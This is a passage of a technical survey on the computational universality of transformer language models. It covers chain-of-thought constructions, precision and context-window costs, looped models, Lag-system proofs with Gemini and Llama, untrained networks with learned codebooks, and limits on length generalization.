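To produce step 6, the transformer needs the machine's current state and the symbol under the machine's head. The state is in the latest token. The head started on square 1 and has moved right three times and left twice, so it is on square 2. Steps 2 and 4 both wrote on that square, so the symbol is the 0 that step 4 wrote. If no step had written there, the symbol would come from the original input or be blank. The transformer can then look up the machine's rule for that state and symbol and write the next token.

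Attention can do this by averaging the moves over all earlier tokens, which gives the head's displacement divided by the number of tokens. Another attention step can then find the latest token that wrote on the head's current square. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, built a transformer that works this way, with one layer that reads the input and three that write the output. The first of the three applies the machine's rule to each logged step, the second works out the head positions and the third finds the last write. For a machine with $Q$ states and $S$ symbols, the transformer represents each token as a list of $2Q + 4S + 11$ numbers, or only 49 for a machine with 15 states and two symbols.

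If the machine is universal, the result is a single transformer that takes its program as part of the prompt. But Pérez and colleagues assumed hard attention, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight, and numbers of unlimited precision, which they needed to mark positions in the text. At fixed precision their transformer isn't universal, because it has only finitely many different position marks and its output depends only on the proportions in which the marked symbols occur.

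*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reduced the precision to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. It also used the decoder-only design of current language models, with small changes to the attention and layer normalisation.

The main difficulty in their proof is comparing head positions. At token $i$, averaging gives the head's square as $x/i$, and at token $j$ it gives $y/j$. The denominators differ, so $x$ and $y$ can be equal when the two averages are not. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to form the list $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ and use layer normalisation to rescale it to length 1. Rescaling removes the common factor $1/i$, so the result depends only on $x$. The match between squares $x$ and $y$ is then

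$$\frac{xy + 1}{\sqrt{(x^2+1)(y^2+1)}},$$

which is 1 if $x = y$ and less than 1 otherwise.

The match between squares 2 and 3 is 0.990. The match between squares 100 and 101 is only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ below 1, and a 32-bit number can't record a difference that small so close to 1. So this construction can fail on ordinary hardware after a short computation, even though the precision it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length.

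### Making the proof work on real hardware

Real transformers use softmax attention and often round their numbers to 16 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, built a transformer that works under both conditions.

In its ideal form, before softmax and rounding disturb it, the numbers passed between its layers are all −1, 0 or 1. It writes a position in binary across several neurons, so a million positions take 20 neurons instead of one very precise number. A wrong position differs from the right one in at least one binary digit, so its attention score is always clearly lower. If the best score beats the next by $\beta$, switching from hard attention to softmax over $n$ tokens changes the weights by at most

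$$2n e^{-\beta}$$

in total. With a million tokens and a gap of 20, that is about 0.4%. Extra layers then push any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to the exact number, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

The network has to be larger, because a single average would need too much precision to locate the head. Instead, the transformer writes out the head's position in binary every so often and adds the later moves one layer at a time. It finds the last write to a square by binary search, which takes one round for each binary digit of a position. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of the longest run the transformer has to handle, and so does the width. None of these transformers is strictly universal, because each works only up to a certain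 number of steps. But going from a million steps to a trillion only roughly doubles the number of layers.

Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one proof, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), that a single softmax transformer can work at every length. The number of tokens in the proof's construction grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the precision grows in proportion to it.

### What a longer chain of thought adds

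Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. These are the results for an input of $n$ tokens and a fixed number of layers:

| Tokens written | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Some or all of TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most those that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, and at most those that need memory proportional to $n$ |
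| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P (polynomial time) |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The last row is the universality result, which the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also states.

A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If an input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes only ten yes-or-no tokens, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* to show that, in their model of a transformer, a chain whose length is logarithmic in the input length stays within the circuit class that bounds a single pass.

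A chain as long as the input is enough to track five cups through any number of swaps, because the model can write down the new order after each swap. Predicting Rule 110 takes a longer chain. The model can write out each row one cell at a time, looking back at three earlier cells for each new one, so $n$ steps from a row of $n$ cells take roughly $n^2$ tokens.

A transformer with a polynomial chain of thought can solve exactly the problems in P. Each pass takes polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and so does a polynomial number of passes, so the transformer can't go beyond P. It can solve every problem in P because the log uses one token per machine step, which fits any polynomial-time computation into a polynomial number of tokens. Some problems provably take exponential time, such as finding the winner in chess generalised to boards of any size, so no transformer can solve them with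 a polynomial chain of thought. Even for problems in P, the polynomial may be impractically large. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for so many passes is likely to be intractable.

Li and colleagues' main theorem looks stronger. They showed that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers and a width proportional to $\log n$ can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by generating $T$ tokens. Each token gives the output of one gate. Attention fetches that gate's inputs, and the next layer applies AND, OR or NOT.

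But the transformer needs a description of the circuit's wiring. Li and colleagues put this in the position embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode each token's position. The embedding for a position contains the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Each input length therefore has its own embeddings, and in effect its own program. A family of these transformers, like a family of unrelated circuits, can solve undecidable problems, but that extra power comes from the choice of embeddings. The theorem is good evidence that writing tokens allows long serial computations, but it doesn't provide one universal machine.

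Their experiments support the point about serial computation. They trained small transformers on four tasks, including combining a list of rearrangements of five items. The transformers could solve that task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of the five items at random. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 2 with the prime 997, the first four results are 4, 16, 256 and 731. A single layer was enough for this task if the model could write down each result.

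A chain of thought also gives the model more correct answers to learn from, which might have explained the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore trained other transformers to output the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These did worse than the transformers that used a chain of thought on all three tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial.

### The window sets the size of the memory

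A log keeps every step, so simulating a million steps takes a context window of at least a million tokens, even if the machine uses only 1,000 squares of tape. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that a window proportional to the number of squares is enough.

The transformer's window can be treated as a queue, where each new token enters at one end and the oldest token drops out at the other. Suppose the tape reads a, b, c, d and the head is on b. The queue starts at the head and wraps around, so it reads b, c, d, a. If the machine replaces b with x and moves right, the transformer writes x, b drops out, and the queue becomes c, d, a, x. The front of the queue is now c, which is the square under the head.

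Moving left takes more tokens because the transformer has to rotate the queue nearly all the way round. In this example it also copies c and d, giving d, a, x, c and then a, x, c, d. On a tape of $s$ squares, one step of the machine can take about $s$ tokens.

To do this, the transformer needs only the symbol under the head, which the oldest token gives, and the machine's state, which the tokens also carry. It has to identify the oldest token, but it doesn't need to count or compare positions. So its weights can have a fixed number of digits, and the same weights work for every window length. Only the numbers that mark a token's distance from the end of the text have to change with the window length, and Li and Wang give a formula for them. The negative result of Pérez and colleagues doesn't apply here, because their transformer never drops old tokens and has to use the same position marks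 at every length.

Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with a window of $s$ tokens by storing the last $s$ tokens and calculating the next one, which takes memory proportional to $s$. Together, the two results mean that a transformer of this kind with a window proportional to $s$ can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s$.

A model with a fixed window is therefore a machine with bounded memory, no matter how long it runs. But it has so many possible states that it can run for a very long time without repeating one. Some problems, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban on boards of any size, need little memory but seem to need exponential time. A transformer could solve these with a window of polynomial length if it could write an exponential number of tokens.

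Li and Wang suggest that a transformer could run Levin's universal search, which would give it a form of general reasoning ability without anyone writing a program for the task. This is correct as a statement about what is computable. But Levin's search is impractically slow even for short programs, and the queue makes every step slower.

The slowdown from the queue itself can be much smaller. For any $c > 0$, however small, a transformer of fixed size with enough attention heads and layers needs only $s^c$ tokens per step.

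Another way to save space is to write summaries. In Brösamle and Eckstein's second construction, the transformer logs steps for a while, then writes out the whole tape with the machine's state and head positions. The software around the model deletes everything else, and the transformer carries on from the summary. The software only has to look for the markers around the summary, so the transformer still does the computing. Making each stretch of logging about as long as the summary before it keeps the text from growing too long without wasting tokens on frequent summaries.

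For a machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 squares, the plain log needs a million tokens and a window of a million tokens, ignoring constant factors. Li and Wang's queue needs a window of 1,000 but up to a billion tokens in total. With summaries, a million tokens and a window of 1,000 are enough.

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which of these requirements matter in practice. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku-solving program that guesses and backtracks when a guess fails. A six-layer model learned this well when it wrote a summary after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, a model of the same size trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens began to fail well before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit their theory, in which longer computations need more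 depth, better than the proofs in which longer computations need more precision.

A larger model that used summaries was trained only on Sudoku puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens to solve. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which take between one million and nine million tokens each. However, a hard Sudoku takes no more memory than an easy one, because the grid is the same size. The result is evidence that a trained transformer can keep following a procedure for a very long time, but it doesn't test whether the transformer could manage a larger memory.

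### The costs side by side

The following table compares the proofs for a Turing machine that takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ squares. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors:

| Construction | Tokens written | Window | Precision | Depth and width | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | $t$ | $t$ | Unlimited | Fixed | Hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | $t$ | $t$ | $\log t$ | Fixed | Hard |
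| Li and colleagues | $t \log t$ | $t \log t$ | Fixed | Fixed depth, width $\log t$ | Softmax |
| Li and Wang | $t \times s$ | $s$ | Fixed | Fixed | Hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, log only | $t$ | $t$ | $\log \log t$ | $\log t$ | Softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | $t$ | $s$ | $\log \log s$ | $\log s$ | Softmax |

The context window grows in every row because it has to hold the Turing machine's tape. Li and Wang's result shows that nothing else has to grow, at least with hard attention. All of these proofs use weights chosen by hand, so they show what a network can compute but not whether training would find those weights.

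### Repeating without writing

A looped transformer runs its layers repeatedly, passing lists of numbers instead of tokens from one round to the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares this with chain of thought.

A calculation can be broken into small operations, some of which need the results of others. A chain of thought handles one operation per token, so the number of tokens depends on the number of operations. A looped transformer can do all the operations that are ready in one loop, so the number of loops depends on the length of the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For example, combining 1,024 rearrangements of five cups in pairs takes 1,023 operations, so a chain of thought would need 1,023 tokens. Those operations can be done in ten rounds, so a looped transformer would need ten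 loops.

The looped transformer gains its speed by using a larger network. In Xu and Sato's construction, it has a separate set of neurons for every operation, so it must grow with the size of the calculation. The model with a chain of thought only has to be large enough for one operation at a time, because it can store its results in the text.

Xu and Sato also found an advantage for chains of thought. For some counting problems, nobody knows a fast exact method, but a fast method that makes random choices gives a good estimate. A language model that picks its tokens at random can carry out such methods. Under standard assumptions, Xu and Sato's looped transformers can't do this for every such problem. These looped transformers are deterministic, so the advantage may come from randomness rather than from writing tokens.

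According to Xu and Sato, Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that looped transformers are Turing-complete, and Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that they can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought. But memory is still limited, because running the block more times doesn't add any. A looped transformer with a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers has about 65 million bits of memory for a text of 1,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 17,000 bits in the tokens themselves. Adding filler tokens provides more memory, but as Pérez and colleagues pointed out about a similar kind of looped network, there is no general way to work out in advance how much a computation will need.

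Some latent-reasoning models avoid this problem by feeding a list of numbers back in at a new position after each pass, where an ordinary language model would add a token. Their memory grows as they run, and each step can store much more than a token can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits.

Using all that room reliably may be difficult. When a model picks a token, it discards any small errors in the numbers used to choose it, so the next pass starts from an exact symbol. A list of numbers fed straight back in keeps its errors, which can add up over a long computation, as they did in the LSTM's counters. A latent-reasoning model that ran a universal machine at fixed precision would need a way to correct these errors, such as the extra layers in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction.

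## Are existing language models universal, even before training?

The proofs about chains of thought use weights that theorists chose by hand, so they don't apply directly to the models people use. Starting in 2023, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans and several colleagues studied unmodified models. They proved that three trained language models could simulate a universal machine, and later that small untrained networks could too. Each proof relies on software that runs the model in a loop, and the one for untrained networks also relies on a trained codebook.

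### A language model with an outside memory

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a memory that stores pieces of text under labels. One entry holds the current prompt, another holds the position of a Turing machine's head, and each square of the tape has its own entry.

The system simulates the universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has a prompt that gives its rules as an if-statement. In state A, for example, if the head is on a 1, the machine leaves the 1, moves right and stays in A. Otherwise, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. The software looks up the symbol under the head, inserts it into the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. The model must reply with the correct instruction. The software then stores the new symbol, moves the head one position and fetches the next state's prompt.

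Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there were 29 prompts to check. Flan-U-PaLM gave the correct output for all of them. No other prompt ever occurs, so the combined system is universal.

The other models Schuurmans tried failed. Flan-U-PaLM was unreliable with if-then-else statements, so he wrote every rule as a plain if-then statement. He also tried a universal machine with six states and four symbols, but its longer chains of conditions worked only when he added extra states.

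Here the model only chooses between two instructions that are both in the prompt, and the software's own text substitution could have made that choice. If the memory stored the instructions under labels such as A0 and A1, the software could build the right label from the state and the symbol. The system would then be universal even if the model only repeated its prompt.

### Reading at the front and writing at the end

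In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini acknowledged that the outside software had weakened the earlier result. They replaced the labelled memory with a single string of symbols and ran the model as a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. At each step, a Lag system looks up the first few symbols of its string in a table of rules, appends the matching rule's symbols to the string, and deletes the first symbol.

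In this small example, the symbols are letters and each rule covers two of them. The system appends a copy of the first letter, capitalized if the second letter is a capital and in lower case otherwise.

| Step | String | First two letters | Letter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abCd | ab | a |
| 2 | bCda | bC | B |
| 3 | CdaB | Cd | c |
| Result | daBc | | |

If we treat the string as a circle, the letters are still in the order a, b, c, d, but the capital has moved one place to the left, from C to B. Schuurmans and colleagues use the same method to move a Turing machine's head to the left. Each symbol in their system records the contents of one square of the tape and, if the head is there, the machine's state.

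Moving right is much harder. A symbol can react only to the symbol after it, so information travels left. To go one place to the right, a signal has to travel nearly all the way round the circle and stop at the correct moment. Schuurmans and colleagues manage this with a fast signal and a slow one, which they compare to the second hand and minute hand of a clock. On a string of $n$ symbols, a left move takes $2n$ steps, and a right move that stays within the existing tape takes

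$$n(n-1)^2 + 3n.$$

On a tape of 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400. With Li and Wang's queue, a move on the same tape takes at most about 100 tokens, because their transformer can read the whole queue at once.

The string must also grow when the Turing machine needs more tape. When the head reaches a marker at the end of the tape, the system appends two symbols, a blank square and a new end marker. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules in the 2024 system append two symbols. Without them, every step would delete one symbol and add one, so the string would never grow and the system couldn't be universal.

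### Running a language model as a Lag system

A language model can become a Lag system by replacing the rule table. The software stores the string and, at each step, sends the model a fixed system prompt followed by the first two symbols. It then adds the reply to the end of the string and moves forward one symbol. The model ends each reply with a stop token, so a reply can be one or two symbols long.

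This differs from ordinary decoding, in which each new token goes directly after the text the model has just read. Here the output may go a million symbols further on. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this may look peculiar, since the model was trained to predict the next token. They point out that the two procedures are the same when the whole string fits in the context window. But the simulation uses a window of two symbols on strings of at least three, so it always depends on the unusual procedure.

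They first tested Gemini 1.5 Pro this way, and it applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Google has since retired that model, so outsiders can no longer check the result. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore repeated the proof with one of Meta's Llama 4 models, whose weights are public, and a smaller system of 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, each a pair of tokens. They found a working system prompt by automated trial and error, revising it based on which rules the model had got wrong.

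### Why checking 1,857 rules is enough

There are infinitely many possible strings, but the model only ever receives the system prompt and two symbols. The 249 symbols form 62,001 possible pairs, and a properly started simulation uses only the 1,857 in the rule table until the machine halts.

If the model handles all 1,857 correctly, its first step produces the same string as the Lag system would. The next pair is therefore also in the table, so the second step is correct too, and so is every step after it. The Lag system simulates the universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, so the model with its loop is universal.

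The argument requires the model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so the researchers fixed the random seeds and always took the most likely token. Even rare errors would matter because the simulations are so long. If one reply in a million were wrong at random, a single right move on 100 symbols would go wrong about 62% of the time.

### The rules are in the prompt

The system prompt for Llama 4 contains the complete list of 1,857 rules, and the one for Gemini contains several copies of its list. At each step, the model has to find the line that begins with the two given symbols and copy the rest of it. This requires accurate retrieval from a long text, but no planning or arithmetic.

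Schuurmans and colleagues proved that much simpler models can also be universal. An n-gram model, a standard tool long before neural language models, predicts the next word from a table of short word sequences. A 4-gram model, whose sequences are four tokens long, is universal when it runs in the same kind of loop, because its table can list the rules.

Llama 4 has an advantage over such a table because its rules come from the prompt, so one could give it a different table to follow without changing its weights. But the proof covers only one table, and any other would need its own check. Schuurmans and colleagues expect almost all released language models to pass the test with a suitable prompt. That seems likely, since the task is only lookup and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

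### The loop decides how powerful the system is

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the software around a model affects its computing power more than the transformer does. They consider a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, and compare what it can do with different kinds of software:

| What the software does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary when the window is full | At most a finite automaton |
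| Adds one token per step to the end of a queue | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| Adds one or two tokens per step to the end of a queue | A Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | A Turing machine |

The second and third rows differ only in whether a step can add an extra token. The first row is relevant to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which have commands that replace earlier text with a summary. With summaries alone, a fixed model can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because it eventually has to discard part of the first. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction with summaries avoids this limit because its window grows with the tape.

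The software must also be simple for the result to be evidence about the model. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that lets its model run Python programs is universal regardless of the model. The loop in the Gemini and Llama proofs is simple enough, since it only moves symbols through a queue. But it supplies all of the memory, so the universal system is the model and the loop together.

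### Networks that nobody trained

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with an "(admittedly extreme) conjecture" that a randomly initialised language model is almost certainly a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network: an attention network with eight heads, a recurrent network, and a "meta-gradient" network, which adjusts a small linear network by gradient descent as it reads each symbol and resets it for the next sequence. They set each network's initial weights at random and then froze them.

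An untrained network can't follow a written list of rules, so instead of using a system prompt, the researchers trained a codebook that gives each symbol its own vector (a list of numbers). An encoder network turned symbols into vectors, and a decoder network turned vectors back into symbols. At each step, the frozen network took the vectors for two symbols and produced a new vector, which the software rounded to the nearest one in the codebook. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder, using all 1,857 rules in every update, until the rounded outputs matched the table.

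The researchers allowed up to 20,000 updates and used 30 random initialisations. When the vectors had 64 numbers, every run of every architecture found a codebook that got all the rules right, in some cases after about 1,000 updates. Some architectures also succeeded with shorter vectors.

Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that training does not give language models their computing power but improves their programmability, meaning how easily someone can get them to do what they want. A trained model responds to plain language, while an untrained one needs a specially constructed code. Schuurmans (2025), in *Language Models and Computation*, likewise describes decoding as universal "even without pre-training".

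The experiment is good evidence that suitable codebooks are common for small random networks. All 30 attempts succeeded, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so it doesn't establish the "almost certainly" in the conjecture. It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the frozen networks.

### Is the program in the codebook?

Each rule's output is one of 249 symbols, which takes about eight bits to specify, so the table of 1,857 rules needs about 14,800 bits. The codebook has 250 entries, counting the stop symbol, with 64 numbers each, so training can adjust 16,000 numbers. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 512,000 bits.

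That is plenty of room for the rule table, which is also simpler than its length suggests. A fixed procedure generates the Lag system from a 15-state Turing machine that takes fewer than 200 bits to describe. The program may therefore be mostly in the codebook, with the random network acting as a generic way to mix two vectors.

The frozen network still has to combine two symbols in a way that depends on both of them and on their order. If it always returned its first input, for example, the system would rotate the string forever, no matter what codebook it used. But many functions meet this requirement, including some that nobody would call computers.

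One way to test this would be to train codebooks for random tables of the same size. If these codebooks were just as easy to find, the codebook would be memorising whatever table it was given, and success with a universal table would reveal little about the network. Another would be to replace the network with a very simple formula for mixing two vectors.

The freedom to adjust the vectors probably matters a great deal. Suppose an untrained model had a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the researchers could choose only which token stood for each symbol. That would allow about $2^{4{,}150}$ possible codebooks. If the model's replies were random picks from the 250 chosen tokens, any one codebook would get every rule right with a probability of about $2^{-14{,}800}$, so almost certainly none would work. Untrained networks aren't random functions, so this estimate is rough, but a codebook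 of ordinary tokens would be much harder to find than one of adjustable vectors.

It is also debatable whether the system counts as untrained. The learned codebook does the same job as two parts of an ordinary language model: the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into tokens. Developers train both layers along with the rest of the model. The learned codebook also acts at every step of the simulation, whereas the codebook in the proof for Llama 4 only translates the string at the start and the end.

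*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained only the embedding layers of random transformers and froze the rest. The paper argues that if a network then performs a task, it could already do so before training, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". Whether that is a fair description depends on how much of the task the encoding contains.

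The same question arises when the added information is in a prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a random transformer with one attention layer act as a kernel estimator. This standard statistical method predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to the closest ones. The examples determine which function the network approximates, and the random weights provide a way to average them.

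### Can a free choice of code make anything a computer?

Philosophers have long worried that almost any object could count as a computer under the right labels. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A rock, for instance, passes through slightly different physical states as it warms. If an automaton goes through states 1, 2 and 1, we can label the rock's first and third states "1" and its second state "2". Under those labels, the rock has carried out the automaton's computation.

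David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that labels like these describe only the run that happened, whereas a system that implements an automaton would also have followed the automaton's rules from a different starting state. He found even this condition too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton that takes no input. So he also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system.

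The untrained networks meet both conditions. Lewandowski and colleagues fix the codebook before the simulation starts and use it for every program and input. The codebook has to work for all 1,857 pairs, including any that a particular run never reaches. Each symbol also has its own place in the string, so the parts of the simulated tape are separate parts of the system.

The codebook can't contain the results of the computation either. It translates one symbol at a time, so encoding a string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 lookups, however long the program will run. A finite table like this can't determine in advance which of infinitely many programs will halt. If the system correctly runs a program for a billion steps, the computation must happen during those steps. By contrast, an encoding that finds the answer first and then points to it in the digits of π does the computation before the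 system runs.

The encoding objection doesn't refute the claim that these systems are universal. Because the code works symbol by symbol, the encoding can't perform an unbounded computation, but it could still supply the finite set of rules, which is all a queue needs to become universal. Pratt showed with two pushdown automata that a combined system can be universal when neither of its parts is. In such cases, it may be misleading to credit the result to one part.

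### What universality says about a model

A 4-gram table can be universal in this kind of loop, so we learn little about what Llama 4 can do from the fact that it is universal too. If an untrained system is already universal, it follows almost immediately that training adds no computing power, because by the Church-Turing thesis nothing that runs on a digital computer can compute more than a universal machine.

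That holds only if computing power means what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. Training can also change how many steps a task takes and what the network can do in a single pass. The universal simulation needs nearly a million calls to the model to make one move to the right on a short tape. A model that can add two numbers directly in a few tokens has an ability that the simulation is too slow to provide in practice.

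Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that when a language model fails at planning or reasoning, researchers should attribute this to not having found the right prompt, rather than to inherent computational limits. This is true of a model that runs in the special loop for as long as it needs. But a model that has to answer in one pass, or within a few thousand tokens, has inherent limits that no prompt can remove. Most tests of language models use ordinary decoding with some cap on length, so their results have to be judged under those conditions.

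Untrained networks can also do badly when they have to process a whole input directly. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested a frozen random transformer with six layers on Rule 90, one of the simpler elementary cellular automata. After 50,000 training steps, the system's loss was still 0.693, the level for guessing between two equally likely answers. It made some progress on copying and addition but soon stopped improving. Six frozen layers from Gemma, a trained Google model, did better on all three tasks.

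This doesn't contradict the universality result. In the Lag system, an untrained network could run Rule 90 through a simulated Turing machine, handling two symbols at a time. But universality under that code didn't predict whether a random network would be useful for Rule 90 in a more direct setting.

Programmability is closer to what users care about, though Lewandowski and colleagues define it only informally, as how easily one can direct a system's behaviour. One could measure it by how much information and searching someone needs to get a particular result. Asking a trained model to sort a list takes a few words. To sort the same list with one of the untrained networks, a person would have to write a sorting program for the 15-state Turing machine, translate its tape into the Lag system's 249 symbols, and use a codebook already fitted to that network.

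## Does training find universal procedures?

The universality proofs for chains of thought use weights that theorists chose by hand, so they don't show which weights training produces. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples.

Sometimes the examples give gradient descent no direction to follow, because partial progress towards the right procedure doesn't reduce the error. For example, on random strings of 20 bits, a network that adds up 19 of the bits and ignores the last one gets the parity right half the time, which is no better than ignoring the whole string.

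Even if the training error falls to zero, many different procedures fit the same examples. If no training string is longer than 30 bits, a network that computes parity at every length and one that fails from 31 bits onwards give the same outputs on the training strings. A network trained on short computations has learned a universal procedure only if it stays correct on inputs or chains of thought longer than any seen in training, which is called length generalization.

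### From shortcuts to worked steps

In 2022, Delétang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on short strings and tested them on longer ones. Transformers failed on the tasks that need more than a small fixed memory, while some networks with a built-in stack or tape succeeded. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied transformers trained to track a device with a small fixed memory. The networks learned shortcuts that do the work of many steps in a few layers, and these tended to fail on inputs unlike the training data. The transformers in both studies had to answer in a single pass, so no training could have made them universal.

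Later work has focused on chains of thought. If the training text includes the running parity after each bit, every new token depends on only one earlier result and one input bit, so gradient descent gets a useful signal at each step. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a linear next-token predictor, which only adds up weighted contributions from earlier tokens, can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, as long as the training data contains suitable intermediate tokens.

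So worked steps can solve the problem of direction. But writing them out requires a program for the task. Malach's theorem also treats each input length separately, so it doesn't show that a predictor trained on short inputs will handle longer ones.

### A language for what transformers can extend

The best current theory of length generalization uses a small programming language called C-RASP. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". It has no loops and can't look up the contents of a position by its number.

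*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program that checks whether brackets balance when they nest at most four deep. The number of opening brackets minus closing brackets, counted up to each position, must stay between 0 and 4 and must be 0 at the end. For (()) the differences are 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts. For )( the first difference is −1, so it rejects. The same few lines work for a string of any length.

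In 2025, Huang and colleagues connected C-RASP to training by studying an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner is given every example of up to $n$ tokens and picks a transformer that gets them all right, with a penalty that favours simple ones. It can only pick transformers that treat positions uniformly, so that the distance between two tokens matters rather than their place in the text. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once $n$ is large enough, the transformer it picks is also correct on longer inputs.

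Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find universal procedures. But in experiments, transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that can be expressed in the programming language C-RASP, and fail to on other tasks. Parity is one of the tasks they fail on, at least in a single pass, even though it is in the circuit class TC0.

### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

A chain of thought makes some transformers universal, but with a fixed vocabulary it doesn't remove the limits on what they can learn to extend to longer inputs. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. If a C-RASP program can write the whole chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, then however long the chain is, the problem is in TC0, the class that already limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

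In the proof, Alice holds the input and Bob writes the chain of thought. A transformer reads from left to right, so nothing Bob writes can change what the program computed at the input positions. Alice only has to send him the program's counts at the end of the input, plus a few from the positions just before it. No count can exceed the input length $N$. With three counts and 1,000 input tokens, Alice has at most $1{,}001^3$, or about a billion, possible messages.

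In general the number of messages is at most a fixed power of $N$. A circuit can therefore compute Alice's counts with threshold gates and look up the answer in a table that lists how Bob's chain would end for each possible message. The table has one entry per message, even if Bob would write a trillion tokens.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most theorists believe, no chain of this kind can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. The idealised learner then also keeps making errors for some choice of longer test lengths, however long its training examples become. Kraus and colleagues expect the same for the position encodings common in current models.

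This is compatible with *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), although the two results seem to conflict. That paper proves that C-RASP with a chain of thought can carry out every computation whose input is a string of identical letters. Its construction simulates Minsky's counter machines, which suits a language built on counting. Both results can hold because the circuits in the other proof can have an unrelated table for each input length. There is only one string of $n$ identical letters, so the circuit for length $n$ only has to store one answer, and the proof doesn't require a method for finding it.

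C-RASP chains are therefore universal if the program is given as a number written in identical letters, but a 100-bit program would take up to about $10^{30}$ letters. Jiang and colleagues show that on ordinary strings the chains can't even recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions. After the first 50 letters of a 100-letter string, a C-RASP program with three counts can be in at most $51^3$ states, about 133,000, but a two-letter alphabet allows about $10^{15}$ different first halves, so the program can't distinguish them all.

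Jiang and colleagues restored full universality by letting the program also use the relative positions of two tokens. The idealised learner can extend these chains too. But according to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet trained a language model with the position encodings this requires.

### Copying and finding the latest value

To run a Turing machine in its chain of thought, a transformer has to copy parts of the tape or keep track of where the head is. One way to copy is to find where the last few symbols appeared earlier in the text and write the symbol that followed them. This fails if the same few symbols appear in two places and are followed by different symbols.

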